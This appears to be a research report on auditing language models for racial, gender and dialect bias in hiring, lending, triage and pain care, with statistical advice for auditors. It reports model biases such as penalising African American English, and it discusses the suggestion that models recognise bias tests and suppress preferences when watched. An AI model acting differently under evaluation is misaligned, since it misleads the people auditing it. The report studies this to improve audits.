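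The reversal did not appear. The gap between Black and White names in hiring differed by only 0.01 standard deviations between rating and ranking, with a 95% interval from −0.15 to 0.17. None of the 36 contrasts was statistically significant after correction. Precision varied widely between fields, though, as the results for Black and White names show.

| | Hiring | Lending | Triage |
|---|---|---|---|
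| Rating advantage for Black names, in points | 0.047 | 0.045 | 0.003 |
| 95% interval | 0.002 to 0.092 | 0.016 to 0.074 | −0.015 to 0.021 |
| Smallest rating gap the study could reliably detect | 0.064 | 0.042 | 0.026 |
| Smallest ranking gap it could reliably detect, in positions | 0.074 | 0.132 | 0.232 |

In hiring, the rating advantage of 0.047 points is about half the 0.090 that Lukk found. It may still be real, since four of the five models showed an advantage in the same direction and the intervals in hiring and lending exclude zero before correction. When the researchers reran two models with reasoning switched on, the average advantage fell from 0.075 to 0.009. On the yes-or-no question, models shortlisted 56% of candidates, and the gap between Black and White names was only 0.2 percentage points.

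The first hiring sample was too small to settle the question of a ranking penalty. Having seen that result, Vohra and Ravikiran added 600 disguised bundles to the original 150. The combined estimate was 0.008 positions, with a standard error of 0.027. An equivalence test at the 5% level uses a 90% interval, and the end furthest from zero is:

0.008 + 1.645 × 0.027 ≈ 0.052

This lies within the margin of 0.067, so the data exclude a penalty of the published size. However, the calculation is for Black names, while Lukk's penalty of 0.067 fell on Asian claimants, so the result is weaker evidence about Asian job candidates.

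Lending and triage had no extra bundles. A study's detection limit is the smallest effect it has an 80% chance of detecting, which is about 2.8 standard errors. For ranking, the limit was 0.132 positions in lending and 0.232 in triage. Even an estimate of zero could not have ruled out penalties of up to 0.077 positions in lending and 0.137 in triage, both outside the margin. Given the published standard errors, a true penalty of 0.067 would have reached significance about 30% of the time in lending and 13% in triage, before any correction. The study would have missed a triage penalty of 0.2 positions, or one lost place in every five rankings, about a third of the time.

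The gap in the evidence matters more for triage than for lending. A lender usually judges one applicant at a time, and the rating results put a fairly tight limit on how large any bias there could be. An emergency department decides who goes first, which is closer to ranking, where the study is least precise. Morla and colleagues also cite an audit of emergency-department records that did find a gender disparity.

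The test with planted disparities shows a similar limit on the results. The analysis estimated planted disparities of 0.50 and 0.25 at 0.48 and 0.19. Its estimates for 0.10 and 0.05 were also close, at 0.08 and 0.03, but it could not distinguish either from zero. The control therefore shows that the method detects moderate disparities, but the dispute is about much smaller ones.

### Why identical candidates are uninformative

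All five models tied all four candidates in every transparent bundle. Lukk had suggested that models split money equally because they recognise a bias test and behave accordingly. He thought they did this only for race and gender, since they almost never split money equally when appeals differed in the cause of need. But the cause of need is a reason to treat appeals differently, so that comparison does not isolate race. Vohra and Ravikiran made a better comparison with bundles in which only a hobby or neighbourhood differed, and the models tied all the candidates in those too.

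In a separate session, the researchers showed each model the request it had received earlier and asked what it was for. Without being offered any options, the models described 89% of the transparent bundles, and 89% of the hobby and neighbourhood bundles, as tests of fairness or bias. Identical content and a recognisable test always occurred together, so the study does not show which of them caused the ties. The instructions also allowed equal ranks for equal priority, so a tie was a sensible answer to four copies of the same application.

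A format that always produces ties cannot measure a preference. A model might tie the candidates because it has no racial preference, because it suppresses one when it detects a test, or because race influences it only when candidates also differ in other ways. Employers also almost never receive four identical résumés. All the study's evidence on ranking therefore comes from the disguised bundles.

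The recognition results also depended on how the researchers asked the question. When they offered a list of purposes that included a fairness test, the models chose that option for 70% of disguised bundles and 74% of placebo bundles, which contain no racial comparison. Without the list, the figures were 2% and 5%.

Forbidding ties does not solve the problem, because a model with no preference then has to choose arbitrarily, often by position. *Beyond the Name* (2026) found this position effect in résumé comparisons. Where a model returns probabilities, an auditor can examine those instead. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) tested models that pick from a list of options and attach a probability to each. One commercial model answered "unknown" to 99.5% of ambiguous questions about social groups, yet the probability it gave to the other options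 favoured the stereotyped answer.

### The effect of being listed first

The first candidate in a disguised bundle gained 0.11 positions, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.18. That is 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect on ranking. The difference between these figures is uncertain, so the study shows that position affects the result but not that it matters more than race or sex.

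Order also affected a wider range of decisions. Rozado (2026), in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, had 20 models choose between two people in 24 scenarios. Selection was a benefit in 12 of them, such as a promotion, a university place or an organ transplant, and a harm in the other 12, such as a layoff, an eviction or the removal of a post. Each pair of documents appeared twice, with the sexes swapped. Models chose the first person listed 57.2% of the time in the beneficial scenarios, but order had little or no effect in the harmful ones.

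The effect of gender also depended on whether being selected helped or harmed the person. Models chose women in 56.4% of the beneficial decisions, and the preference was significant in every scenario except triage and organ transplants. In the harmful decisions, such as layoffs and evictions, they chose women 48.7% of the time, so they barely favoured women there. An audit of promotions would therefore have been a poor guide to layoffs, even within the same company. Ethnicity made almost no difference in either group of scenarios.

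An order effect can mean that a model has no preference and picks the first option to break a tie, or that order overrides its preference. Suppose a model values candidate A at 5.0 and candidate B at 5.1, and being listed first adds 0.2. A wins by 5.2 to 5.1 when listed first, and B wins by 5.3 to 5.0 when the order is reversed. The model picks whichever candidate is listed first, as it would if it were indifferent, although it prefers B.

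This example comes from *Fragile Preferences*, in which Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) tested three small models from 2024. They repeated each comparison at a higher temperature and counted how often each candidate won. In one case a model chose one résumé 1.5 times as often as another, even though order alone decided the outcome at temperature zero. The first position had the advantage among strong candidates and the last among weak ones, so an employer could not correct for order by subtracting a fixed bonus for being first.

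### Format, models or materials

Audits of the same kind of decision reach different results, but they usually differ in the question, the models and the cases all at once. There is some evidence that each of these causes the disagreement.

Format alone can change the result. In Rozado's CV experiment, the preference for women almost disappeared when models saw one CV at a time. Format may also explain part of Lukk's reversal, which Vohra and Ravikiran did not reproduce. Their ranking question allowed ties and Lukk's did not, and a model that has to rank equally good candidates may show a slight preference that it would otherwise leave out.

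The choice of model can also change the result. Gao and colleagues asked 14 models the same yes-or-no question and found that the direction of the racial gap differed between models. None of the five models in the three-field audit was among Lukk's 14, and those five may simply be less biased.

In an older study, bias did transfer between fields when the model and answer format stayed the same. Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, asked Claude 2.0 to make 70 kinds of yes-or-no decision, including decisions about mortgages, visas, parole and medical tests. They used another language model to write the scenarios, then varied each person's age, race and gender. Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and people who were not White, and disfavoured people over 60. The direction of the bias was mostly the same across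 decisions and in six rewrites of the questions, though emotional wording enlarged the effect, and stating race outright had a larger effect than implying it through names. The result is historical, since developers have long since replaced Claude 2.0, and it covers only decisions in which "yes" benefits the person.

The third possible cause is the material. An appeal for charity leaves more to judgement than a credit file does. Vohra and Ravikiran reran Lukk's own appeals on their five models and found a rating advantage of 0.193 points for Black claimants and a ranking penalty of 0.064 positions for Asian claimants. Both effects point the same way as the published results, which suggests that something about the appeals produces them, but both intervals include zero, so this is only a hint.

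The disagreement is sharper in lending. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2025) used real mortgage applications and found that several generations of models recommended more denials and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical White ones. The disparities were larger for riskier loans. The audit's twelve synthetic credit files may include too few risky loans to show this disparity, but the mortgage study also used older models and sometimes stated the applicant's race, which could also explain the different results.

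The evidence is strongest for models and format, because researchers have varied each of them while holding the rest constant. Materials plausibly matter too, but the evidence for them is much weaker. No study has varied all three together, so the three-field audit supports only the conclusion that, with these profiles and questions, five current models showed little or no bias in response to names. The audit did not test other cues, such as dialect.

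### Checks for an audit in any field

An audit should include the question format the working system will use, plus at least one other. If a hospital's software ranks patients against each other, finding no bias when it rates them one at a time is not enough. If the system also makes selections that harm people, such as flagging essays for cheating or posts for removal, the auditor needs to test those separately, as Rozado's results for layoffs and promotions show.

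The auditor should run each comparison in both orders. When Mozo Quesada and colleagues swapped the order of the options for 12 models, between 0.0% and 72.6% of choices changed. Averaging the two orders removes the effect of position from the group comparison, but a real applicant appears in only one position. The auditor should therefore also report how often swapping the order changed the decision.

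A planted control tests whether the analysis misses a real bias. The auditor adds known disparities to the data, including the smallest that would matter, and checks that the method recovers them. A placebo comparison tests for the opposite error, finding a bias that does not exist. Morla and colleagues made this error in an early draft, when they compared the spread of scores across six groups with the difference between two identical runs. The range of six random draws averages 2.25 times the difference between two, so noise alone looked like a substantial disparity.

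Neither control helps if the groups received different cases. When Vohra and Ravikiran tested a new wording of the rating question, Black names appeared to score 0.42 points below White names. But the sampling schedule had given the Black names weaker applications. Under the original wording, those applications averaged 2.96, compared with 3.39 for those with White names. Once the comparison used the same applications for both groups, the effect of the wording almost disappeared.

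Finally, the auditor should state the detection limit in units that people in the field understand, and compare it with the smallest harm that would matter there. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so reliably detecting a ranking penalty of 0.067 positions would take about 600 bundles in lending and 1,800 in triage, instead of 150. An auditor who cannot collect that many can still report that a triage penalty above about 0.23 positions is unlikely, which is more useful to a hospital than a statement that the audit found no bias.

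## Names, dialect and other cues give different answers

The three-field audit found almost no response to names, but a dialect, a stated label or an earlier conversation can also reveal who someone is. Auditors often use just one of these cues to represent group membership in general. Two large studies from 2026 compared several cues, and in both, changing the cue could reverse the direction of the bias.

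### Nineteen models and a change of name

In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Petter Törnberg (2026) tested whether the labels that language models give a text change with the apparent ethnicity of its writer. Researchers and companies increasingly use language models for annotation, which means labelling texts, for example as toxic or polite. The study covered 19 models from nine developers, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

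For the first experiment he wrote 211 short introductions, such as "I enjoy quiet moments at home. Routine suits me fine." Each began with one of 200 first names, 40 each for Arab, Asian, Black, Hispanic and White people, and the texts in each pair differed only in the name. The models answered 39 yes-or-no questions about the person, including whether they were hireable, intelligent, lazy or aggressive.

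The result is a paired yes-rate gap, which is the share of "yes" answers for minority names minus the share for White names. Gao and colleagues used the same measure with the opposite sign. A gap of +0.031 means minority names received a "yes" 3.1 percentage points more often than White names.

A t-test then divides the gap by its standard error to check whether it is further from zero than chance would explain. Törnberg ran 2,964 of these tests, one for each combination of model (19), question (39) and minority group (four). At the usual 5% level, about 148 would look significant even if names had no effect. He therefore used the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among the results it accepts. After this correction, only 116 tests (3.9%) remained significant.

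Names from most minority groups scored higher on hireability than White names. Arab names scored 0.076 higher, and the gap was significant in 12 of the 19 models. Black names scored 0.031 higher on average and higher in every model, but the gap was not significant in any of them. Asian names scored 0.030 higher, and Hispanic names scored no higher.

Judgements of character were less favourable. Black names scored 0.060 lower on self-discipline, the largest penalty for any group, and 0.012 higher on aggression. Asian names scored 0.043 higher on intelligence but 0.036 lower on confidence. Hispanic names made a model slightly more likely to call someone poor (+0.022). Most of these gaps are in the same direction in 17 or 18 models, but few are significant in more than four.

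That is partly because each test has only about 750 pairs, even with four million answers in total. If a model changed its answer in a fifth of the pairs, a gap would have to reach roughly 0.05 to pass the correction. The agreement between models is better evidence that the small gaps are real, but it is weaker than 19 independent studies would be because every model saw the same names and texts.

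Two features of the design limit what we can infer about employers from the hireability result. The introductions contain no information about work, so a model has little except the name to go on, whereas a résumé gives it much more. Törnberg also chose the names by how closely a language model associates them with each group. His Arab list includes Arlene, Alain and Rajesh, so the largest gap in the experiment comes from a rather mixed set of names.

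### The same content in a dialect

The second experiment used dialect instead of names. African American Vernacular English (AAVE) is a dialect with its own consistent grammar. For example, "be" can mark something that happens regularly. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) introduced the test for language models. It adapted the matched-guise technique, in which sociolinguists play people recordings in two dialects and ask what the speakers are like.

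Hofmann and colleagues gave models tweets in African American Vernacular English (AAVE), such as one beginning "I be so happy when I wake up", and the same tweets in Standard American English. They compared how likely each model was to describe the speaker with words such as "lazy" or "intelligent". The models' associations with AAVE were more negative than any stereotype of African Americans that psychologists had recorded since the 1930s. In hypothetical trials where the defendant's words were the only evidence, models convicted 68.7% of the time when those words were in AAVE and 62.1% when they were in Standard American English. The newest model tested was GPT-4, so these figures describe older models.

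Törnberg's version used newer models and plain yes-or-no questions. He took 15 introductions and 20 messages expressing frustration or confrontation and rewrote them in AAVE using nine documented features, such as "ain't" and "gon'". The models received no label for dialect or race. The answers to four of the questions show how differently the two cues work.

| Question | Gap for Black names | Models with a significant gap | Gap for AAVE | Models with a significant gap |
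|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hireable | +0.031 | 0 of 19 | −0.305 | 14 of 19 |
| Self-disciplined | −0.060 | 7 of 19 | −0.148 | 9 of 19 |
| Educated speaker | −0.020 | 1 of 19 | −0.688 | 19 of 19 |
| Professional tone | −0.009 | 1 of 19 | −0.774 | 19 of 19 |

The models also rated AAVE speakers less intelligent (−0.179) and their messages angrier (+0.153) and more toxic (+0.091). The effect was strongest in Llama 4 Maverick, which rated 94% of the Standard English introductions professional and none of the AAVE ones. It also rated prison likely for 22% of the AAVE speakers and none of the Standard English speakers.

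Of the 304 dialect tests, 121 (40%) were significant. Törnberg corrected these separately for each model, which is less strict than his correction for names, so the two percentages are not directly comparable. However, the gaps differ so much in size that this hardly matters. A more serious limit is that each test uses only 15 or 20 pairs of texts, all written to a formula. Hofmann and colleagues used tweets from real people and found the same kind of result.

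### How much register can explain

Some of these gaps may reflect the writing rather than the writer. Most offices would consider an introduction containing "ain't" less formal, and a model that rates it that way may be applying their conventions correctly. Törnberg sees no linguistic basis for the penalty, since AAVE follows rules as strictly as Standard English does. That is true of its grammar, but "professional tone" is a social judgement, so the gap on that measure, though the largest in the study, is the weakest evidence of prejudice.

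This defence gets weaker as the questions move from the text to the person. Rating someone an "educated speaker" can partly be a guess about schooling, and hireability depends on the job, since formal writing matters for only some jobs. But a person who says the same thing in another dialect has shown just as much intelligence. A toxic message insults or threatens someone, and the AAVE messages made the same statements as the originals. The anger ratings are slightly less clear because one of the nine features was "real" as an intensifier, which can make a message sound stronger.

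Other experiments also suggest that register isn't the whole explanation. Hofmann and colleagues tested Appalachian English, a dialect of the eastern US mountains, and text with random errors. Neither a general bias against dialects nor one against non-standard spelling accounted for the stereotypes about AAVE.

Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, separated prestige from identity by adding two Nigerian varieties. Nigerian Standard English is the formal variety that schools and institutions use, and Nigerian Pidgin is an everyday language that many people dismiss as broken English. Ten open models judged the speakers as possible tenants, neighbours and roommates. All ten linked AAVE and Pidgin with more negative adjectives than Standard American English, but the stereotypes differed between AAVE and Pidgin, which a simple penalty for informality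 would not produce. The models rated speakers of Nigerian Standard English above Americans as tenants, but below them as the relationship became more personal. Formality cannot explain that change, because the sentences were the same each time. A language model wrote the Nigerian versions, although two native speakers checked them.

### Whether training corrected only the most visible bias

Törnberg suggests that models favour minority names in hiring because developers corrected the bias that is easiest to audit. Anyone can swap Emily for Lakisha and compare the scores, and journalists and regulators have done so for years. A penalty for dialect is harder to notice. Post-training may therefore have overcorrected for names in hiring without correcting bias against dialect or in judgements of character.

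A researcher could test this by comparing the same models before and after post-training, using both cues and asking about both hiring and character. If Törnberg is right, post-training should raise hiring scores for minority names and leave the other gaps roughly unchanged. Several studies cover parts of this comparison.

*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) provides the clearest support. It compares ten models with their base versions from before post-training. In hiring decisions, post-training raised the advantage of Black candidates from about 2% to about 10% and worsened the penalty for disabled candidates. In the one model family whose training data are public, the safety examples mention disability and advocate equality for disabled people less often than they do for race or gender. This fits the idea that training changes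 how models treat the topics its examples cover.

In the same results, the base models already favoured Black candidates slightly, so post-training had no penalty to correct. The weight models gave to qualifications also rose by 235% to 352%, so part of the change may reflect models that had begun to do the task properly. Wang and colleagues stated each candidate's race outright, so their result does not show what happens with names.

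Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, also tested ten pairs of base and post-trained models, using names to signal race and sex, and graduation dates to signal age. They found that post-training made older applicants 3.6% less likely to get a callback, with eight of the ten pairs shifting in this direction. A graduation date is as easy to swap as a name, so ease of auditing cannot alone determine which biases get corrected.

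Törnberg's own figures only partly fit the explanation. Hispanic names had no advantage in hireability, although discrimination research routinely studies Hispanic applicants. Most models also rated Arab, Asian and Hispanic names as more intelligent than White ones, so hireability was not the only judgement that favoured minorities.

The claim that post-training left dialect bias unchanged has better support. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback. When the prompt named African Americans, the favourability of the adjectives the models linked with them rose from 0.22 to 1.05 on a scale from −2 to 2. For AAVE speakers, it moved from −1.15 to −1.03, which could be due to chance. In *Aligned but Blind* (2025), post-training cut the explicit racial bias of Llama 3 70B from 49.6% to 8.1%. But on an indirect test, where "black" and "white"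 could mean either races or colours, the model linked "black" with negative words 64.1% of the time before post-training and 91.4% after it. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found that models ranked the expertise of demographic groups in much the same order before and after instruction tuning, a common form of post-training.

Training data are one reason these cues give different answers. Developers often train a reward model on people's preferences between answers, then use its scores to train the language model. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) found little African American Vernacular English (AAVE) in the public preference datasets it could check. Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, found that reward models scored individual AAVE words above Standard English ones but penalised whole passages in AAVE on some tasks. Training on scores like these does not push a model consistently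 for or against AAVE. Yang also found that models up to GPT-5.5 still solve reasoning problems less well when the question is in AAVE.

The visibility of the cue does not fully explain dialect bias, however. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate matching tweets, one version of each in AAVE, for traits such as intelligence and rudeness. When two of the models saw both versions together, telling them which was in AAVE increased the bias, even though the label made the comparison obvious. The researchers also trained one model to give both versions the same scores. When it rated tweets separately, the gap shrank for only half of the traits. Dialect bias may therefore persist partly because it is hard to remove, even when someone tries.

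There is good evidence that post-training changed stated or obvious bias more than dialect bias. The narrower claim that it corrected name-based bias in hiring and little else is still a hypothesis.

### Four cues for the same group

Törnberg compared two cues. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, compared four, using 14.8 million prompts and three models: GPT-5.2, LLaMA-3.1 8B and OLMo2-7B. In each prompt a user asks whether to see a doctor about a symptom, what salary to request, or whether an employer or someone else is breaking the law. Race and sex should make no difference to any of the answers. The researchers signalled race in four ways:

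- Name: a note in the model's memory gives a first name, such as Tyrone.
- Stated label: the note says that the user is, for example, a Black male.
- Past conversation: the prompt follows an earlier chat by a real user of that group.
- Dialect: GPT-5 nano translated the question into AAVE, and a native speaker checked every translated phrase.

To compare cues, they measured how much each one changed the answers. If a model says "yes" to a question 80% of the time without a cue and 85% of the time with a Black name, the shift is +0.05. They measured each cue's shifts across thousands of questions. The correlation between two cues' shifts shows whether the cues change the same answers in the same way. It is 1 if the shifts rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.

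| What the researchers compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Two lists of names for the same group | 0.99 |
| Two sets of past conversations for the same group | 0.92 |
| Names and stated labels for the same group | 0.84 |
| Past conversations and other cues for the same group | 0.7 |
| Dialect and other cues for the same group | 0.49 |
| Black and White users, with the same kind of cue | 0.98 |

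The kind of cue thus influenced the pattern of answers more than the race it signalled. A Black name changed the answers in almost the same way as a White name did, but AAVE changed them quite differently.

The memory note used to give both names and stated labels may itself change some answers, which would raise the correlation between names and labels and between Black and White users. Each question had only one AAVE version but a hundred Black names from each list, so the dialect shifts contain more random variation, which lowers their correlation with everything else. A correlation also ignores constant differences. If a model suggested $2,000 less to every Black user, the correlation between Black and White users would still be 1.

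For that reason Tonneau and colleagues also divided the average result for Black users by the average for White users, for every cue in nine combinations of model and topic. In eight of the nine, two cues gave ratios on opposite sides of 1, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. GPT-5.2's legal answers, for example, had ratios from 0.96 to 1.02 depending on the cue. All the ratios lay between 0.92 and 1.08, so the gaps were fairly small, but their direction usually depended on the cue.

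An audit with a single cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues about race in 32.4% of cases. The majority is not necessarily right, because three of the seven or eight cues in each comparison were lists of names. These lists nearly always agree with each other, so names counted three times and dialect only once.

Cues give different answers partly because models recognise some more reliably than others. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to guess the user's race, it identified 99% of Black users from a stated label, between 9% and 36% from a name, 10% from dialect and fewer than 1% from a past conversation. An audit that finds no gap between names may therefore have tested a model that did not recognise race from them. A model's guess is only a rough guide to what influences its answers, but GPT-5.2's guesses did predict its answers. For the same question, it suggested salaries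 $1,239 higher when it guessed that the user was Black than when it guessed that the user was White.

Cues also change other features of the prompt. The past conversations made prompts much longer and raised their reading level by about five school grades, while AAVE lowered it by about two thirds of a grade. OLMo2-7B never identified a user as Black from AAVE, yet it suggested salaries 8% lower when the question was in AAVE. In that model, the form of the language alone seems to have caused the disparity. This supports the point about register, but the user gets a lower figure whether or not the model infers their race.

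### Matching the cue to the decision

No single cue represents a group in every setting, so an auditor should use the one that the decision maker will see. A résumé shows a name, while an essay marked without a name still shows a style of writing. A medical note usually states the patient's age and sex, and sometimes race. A moderation system may receive only a post, where dialect is the main cue. Testing that system with names would miss any dialect bias and measure a name bias that rarely has a chance to affect its decisions.

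The rule applies to the particular document, not the whole field. A hiring system that processes cover letters, interview transcripts or social media posts will receive dialect as well as names. A hospital's software may process a doctor's notes, which identify the patient, or messages written in the patient's own style. When a system receives several cues, Tonneau and colleagues advise testing each one and reporting the results separately, because an average would hide the differences.

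The auditor also needs to know how common a cue is. Suppose a model favoured Black names by 3.1 percentage points and penalised AAVE by 30.5, as in Törnberg's experiments, and that one Black applicant in ten wrote in AAVE. If the two effects simply added up, Black and White applicants would get a "yes" at almost the same rate. An impact ratio would show nothing wrong, although Black applicants who wrote in AAVE would be 27 percentage points less likely to get a "yes" than White applicants.

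## Patients with swapped identities in emergency and pain cases

Auditors of medical models mostly change a stated description of the patient, such as race or housing, and keep the symptoms and test results the same. Two of the largest audits of this kind reached different verdicts. In April 2025 a team at Mount Sinai, a New York health system, reported large differences between groups in emergency care. In November 2026 Richard Young and Alice Matthews found almost none in the treatment of pain, as they report in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*

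### Emergency cases with 32 patient descriptions

In the Mount Sinai study, published in Nature Medicine, Mahmud Omar and colleagues gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million answers. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), the patient's background affected recommendations on triage priority, tests, treatment and mental health evaluation. Models recommended advanced scans such as CT or MRI more often for high-income patients, and more often advised no further tests for low-income patients.

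The models also recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment more often for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that these differences remained after correction for multiple tests. Extra care is not always better for the patient, since an unnecessary invasive procedure carries risks and no benefit.

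Models recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups, but sources differ on the baseline. *AI health literacy* reports the figure relative to other groups, while TechTarget, a trade publication, reports it relative to clinical need. Suppose 5% of patients in each group need an assessment, and a model recommends one to 30% of gay patients and 20% of everyone else. It recommends assessments to gay patients six times as often as they need them, but only 1.5 times as often as it does to other patients.

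Some of the same researchers later found a smaller effect in gastroenterology. In *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology*, Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues (2025) gave ten models 100 clinic cases, each in 33 labelled versions and one without a label. The models were more likely to recommend a mental health assessment for homeless, low-income and unemployed patients, and for some transgender patients. The odds of this recommendation were 1.63 times as high for Black homeless patients as for unlabelled patients. If a model recommended an assessment for 20% of unlabelled patients, it would recommend one for about 29% of Black homeless patients.

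### Pain cases matched on the same random seed

American doctors undertreat pain in patients from racial and ethnic minorities compared with White patients, and a model trained on medical text could learn to do the same. To test this, Young and Matthews took six acute-pain cases of their own and 50 from Q-Pain, a public set written by a clinician, and gave each case eight identities, combining four races and two sexes. They signalled identity either with a label, such as "a 38-year-old Black woman", or with a name. The models rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10 and chose a treatment. In the Q-Pain cases, the models decided whether to offer an opioid and whether to give a low or high dose.

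In a pilot, the cases also included patients' numerical ratings of their own pain. The four models copied that number in 61% to 100% of their answers, so they made few judgements of their own that bias could affect. The researchers replaced the number with descriptions of behaviour, such as pacing or guarding an injured leg.

They then paired the answers by both case and random seed. A language model chooses its words partly at random, and the seed fixes the random draws. They compared the answer for a Black woman with the answer for a White man on the same case and seed, then repeated the comparison with other seeds. Matching the case prevents a difference in illness from looking like a difference in treatment. Matching the seed removes some of the random variation, because both answers start from the same draws. The benefit of matching seeds was uneven, and it disappeared when models reasoned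 at length before answering.

The full study covered 17 models in 24 configurations, which differed in model or in settings such as whether reasoning was switched on. The models included GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Beam, an open model released in October 2026. None of the 1,386 comparisons with the White man was significant after correction for the number of tests.

All 574 differences in pain ratings were also equivalent to zero within one point, half the change that researchers regard as clinically important. On the Q-Pain cases, 237 of 238 differences were equivalent to zero within a quarter of a point.

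The opioid results are less precise. On the six acute-pain cases, differences of about 20 percentage points remain possible. On the Q-Pain cases, the tests did not establish equivalence within 10 points for 9 of 238 differences in opioid offers and 16 of 238 in high doses. When the researchers corrected for multiple tests within each configuration instead of across the whole study, six differences remained significant, all favouring Black patients. For example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with reasoning on offered opioids to Black men 10 points more often than to White men.

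Answers varied much more between configurations than between patients. For the White man, the share of high-dose answers ranged from 6% for one configuration of Gemma 3 to 93% for Llama 3.2. Q-Pain's clinician had chosen the low dose in every case, though those choices are not a standard of care. Llama 3.2 gave almost everyone the high dose, so it would pass many bias audits, but this does not make its answers safe. Gemma 3 chose the high dose about 25 percentage points more often through an online service than as a compressed copy on a local computer. The two versions ran on different software, so compression may not be the cause. Even so, a hospital cannot assume that an audit of one version covers the other.

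The choice of names could also have produced a false result. When the White man was called Greg Baker, Gemma 3 rated the pain of the other groups 0.13 points higher on average. When he was called Todd Walsh, the difference was 0.01. An auditor who used only the name Greg Baker might have concluded that the model favoured every other group over White men.

### How often answers change without a swap

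An auditor who counts how many answers change when a patient's identity is swapped needs to know how often they change when the patient stays the same, which is the model's noise floor. *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured it with 16 synthetic medical cases. A model took each case through triage, tests, reassessment, prescribing and documentation ten times with the same patient. The researchers compared every pair of runs on six yes-or-no decisions.

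The main model, which the software identified as Claude Haiku 4.5, gave different answers to the same prompt in 8.7% of comparisons. The rate was 2.2% for moving a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs. The higher rate may be partly due to an unclear question, since the prompt gave no criteria for caution. Across six models, the average rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. Because this noise floor varies by model and by decision, an auditor has to measure it separately for each.

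Suppose an audit presents 1,000 cases with a White patient and again with a Black patient, and the decision to give an opioid changes in 100 of them. This 10% change rate doesn't by itself show substantial bias. If 9% of answers change when the auditor reruns the cases with no swap, about 90 changes would be expected anyway, and the remaining one-point difference is about the size of the sampling error for 1,000 cases.

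That does not show the model is fair, however. Let p be the probability of a "yes" for one identity and q the probability for the other. The chance that two answers differ is:

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = ½[2p(1 − p) + 2q(1 − q)] + (p − q)²

The terms 2p(1 − p) and 2q(1 − q) are the noise floors for the two identities, and the swap adds only the square of the real difference to their average. If the model were 10 percentage points less likely to give Black patients an opioid in every case, the change rate would be one percentage point above that average. The excess in the example could therefore be due to chance or a serious disparity.

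An auditor who measures the noise floor for only one identity can miss a real difference. Suppose a model recommends an opioid for a White patient 50% of the time and for a Black patient with the same injury 60% of the time. The answers differ in 50% of swaps, but they also differ in 50% of reruns for the White patient, so the swap appears to have no effect.

The direction of the changes helps to show whether decisions systematically favour one group. If 52 of the 100 changed decisions favour White patients and 48 favour Black patients, the gap is 0.4 points and is not statistically significant under McNemar's test. If 80 favour White patients and 20 favour Black patients, the gap is 6 points and the test statistic is about 35, far above the 3.84 threshold. The change rate is 10% in both examples. Even a directional test can miss biases that favour different groups in different cases and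 cancel out.

Identity swaps must also be compared with a noise floor measured under the same seed conditions. For one Mistral model in Young and Matthews's study, the opioid decision changed in 17% of reruns with a new seed. Swapping a stated identity changed it in 8% of pairs with the same seed and 19% of pairs with different seeds. The 19% should be compared with the 17%, because both include the effect of a new seed.

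Random changes in the models' answers are unlikely to explain the Mount Sinai results, because they largely cancel out when groups are compared. Omar's team also reran 100 cases five times and, according to Bellibatlu and colleagues, found no significant difference between the runs. Random changes are a bigger problem for an earlier triage audit by Young and Matthews, in which swapping the patient's gender changed between 9.9% and 43.8% of answers, depending on the model. Without a measure of how often the same decisions change at random, it is unclear how much of that was due to gender.

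Auditors can reduce noise by repeating each prompt. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, which tests Chinese models, ran every prompt 25 times. Bellibatlu and colleagues cut their main model's noise floor by 39% by taking the majority of five answers. Setting the temperature to zero removed the noise for three of four models run on a local computer, but a model on an online service still gave inconsistent answers in 2.3% of comparisons. Majority voting and zero temperature both change the system being tested, so they are appropriate only if the hospital will use the model in the same way.

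### Why the two audits disagree

Newer models may be less biased, but that cannot fully explain the difference in results. Q-Pain found differences between groups in GPT-2 and GPT-3, and Young and Matthews found almost none in more recent models on the same cases. But an older generation, GPT-4 and Gemini, had already recommended similar opioid treatment for every race and sex, according to Mass General Brigham's *Generative AI Model Study Shows No Racial or Sex Differences*. *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5 on 500 emergency cases and found no improvement over GPT-4o, and apparently worse results on several measures.

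A better explanation is that the studies tested different attributes. Omar's team varied housing, income and sexuality as well as race and sex, while Young and Matthews varied only race and sex. The best evidence comes from a 2026 triage audit by Jarrett and colleagues, which covered both kinds of attribute and used patient outcomes to judge whether a change in priority was harmful. According to Young and Matthews, the audit found that psychiatric history, homelessness, substance use, age and frequent hospital visits led to harmful changes, but race, language and insurance did not. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) also reports discriminatory triage when researchers varied 32 indirect patient characteristics.

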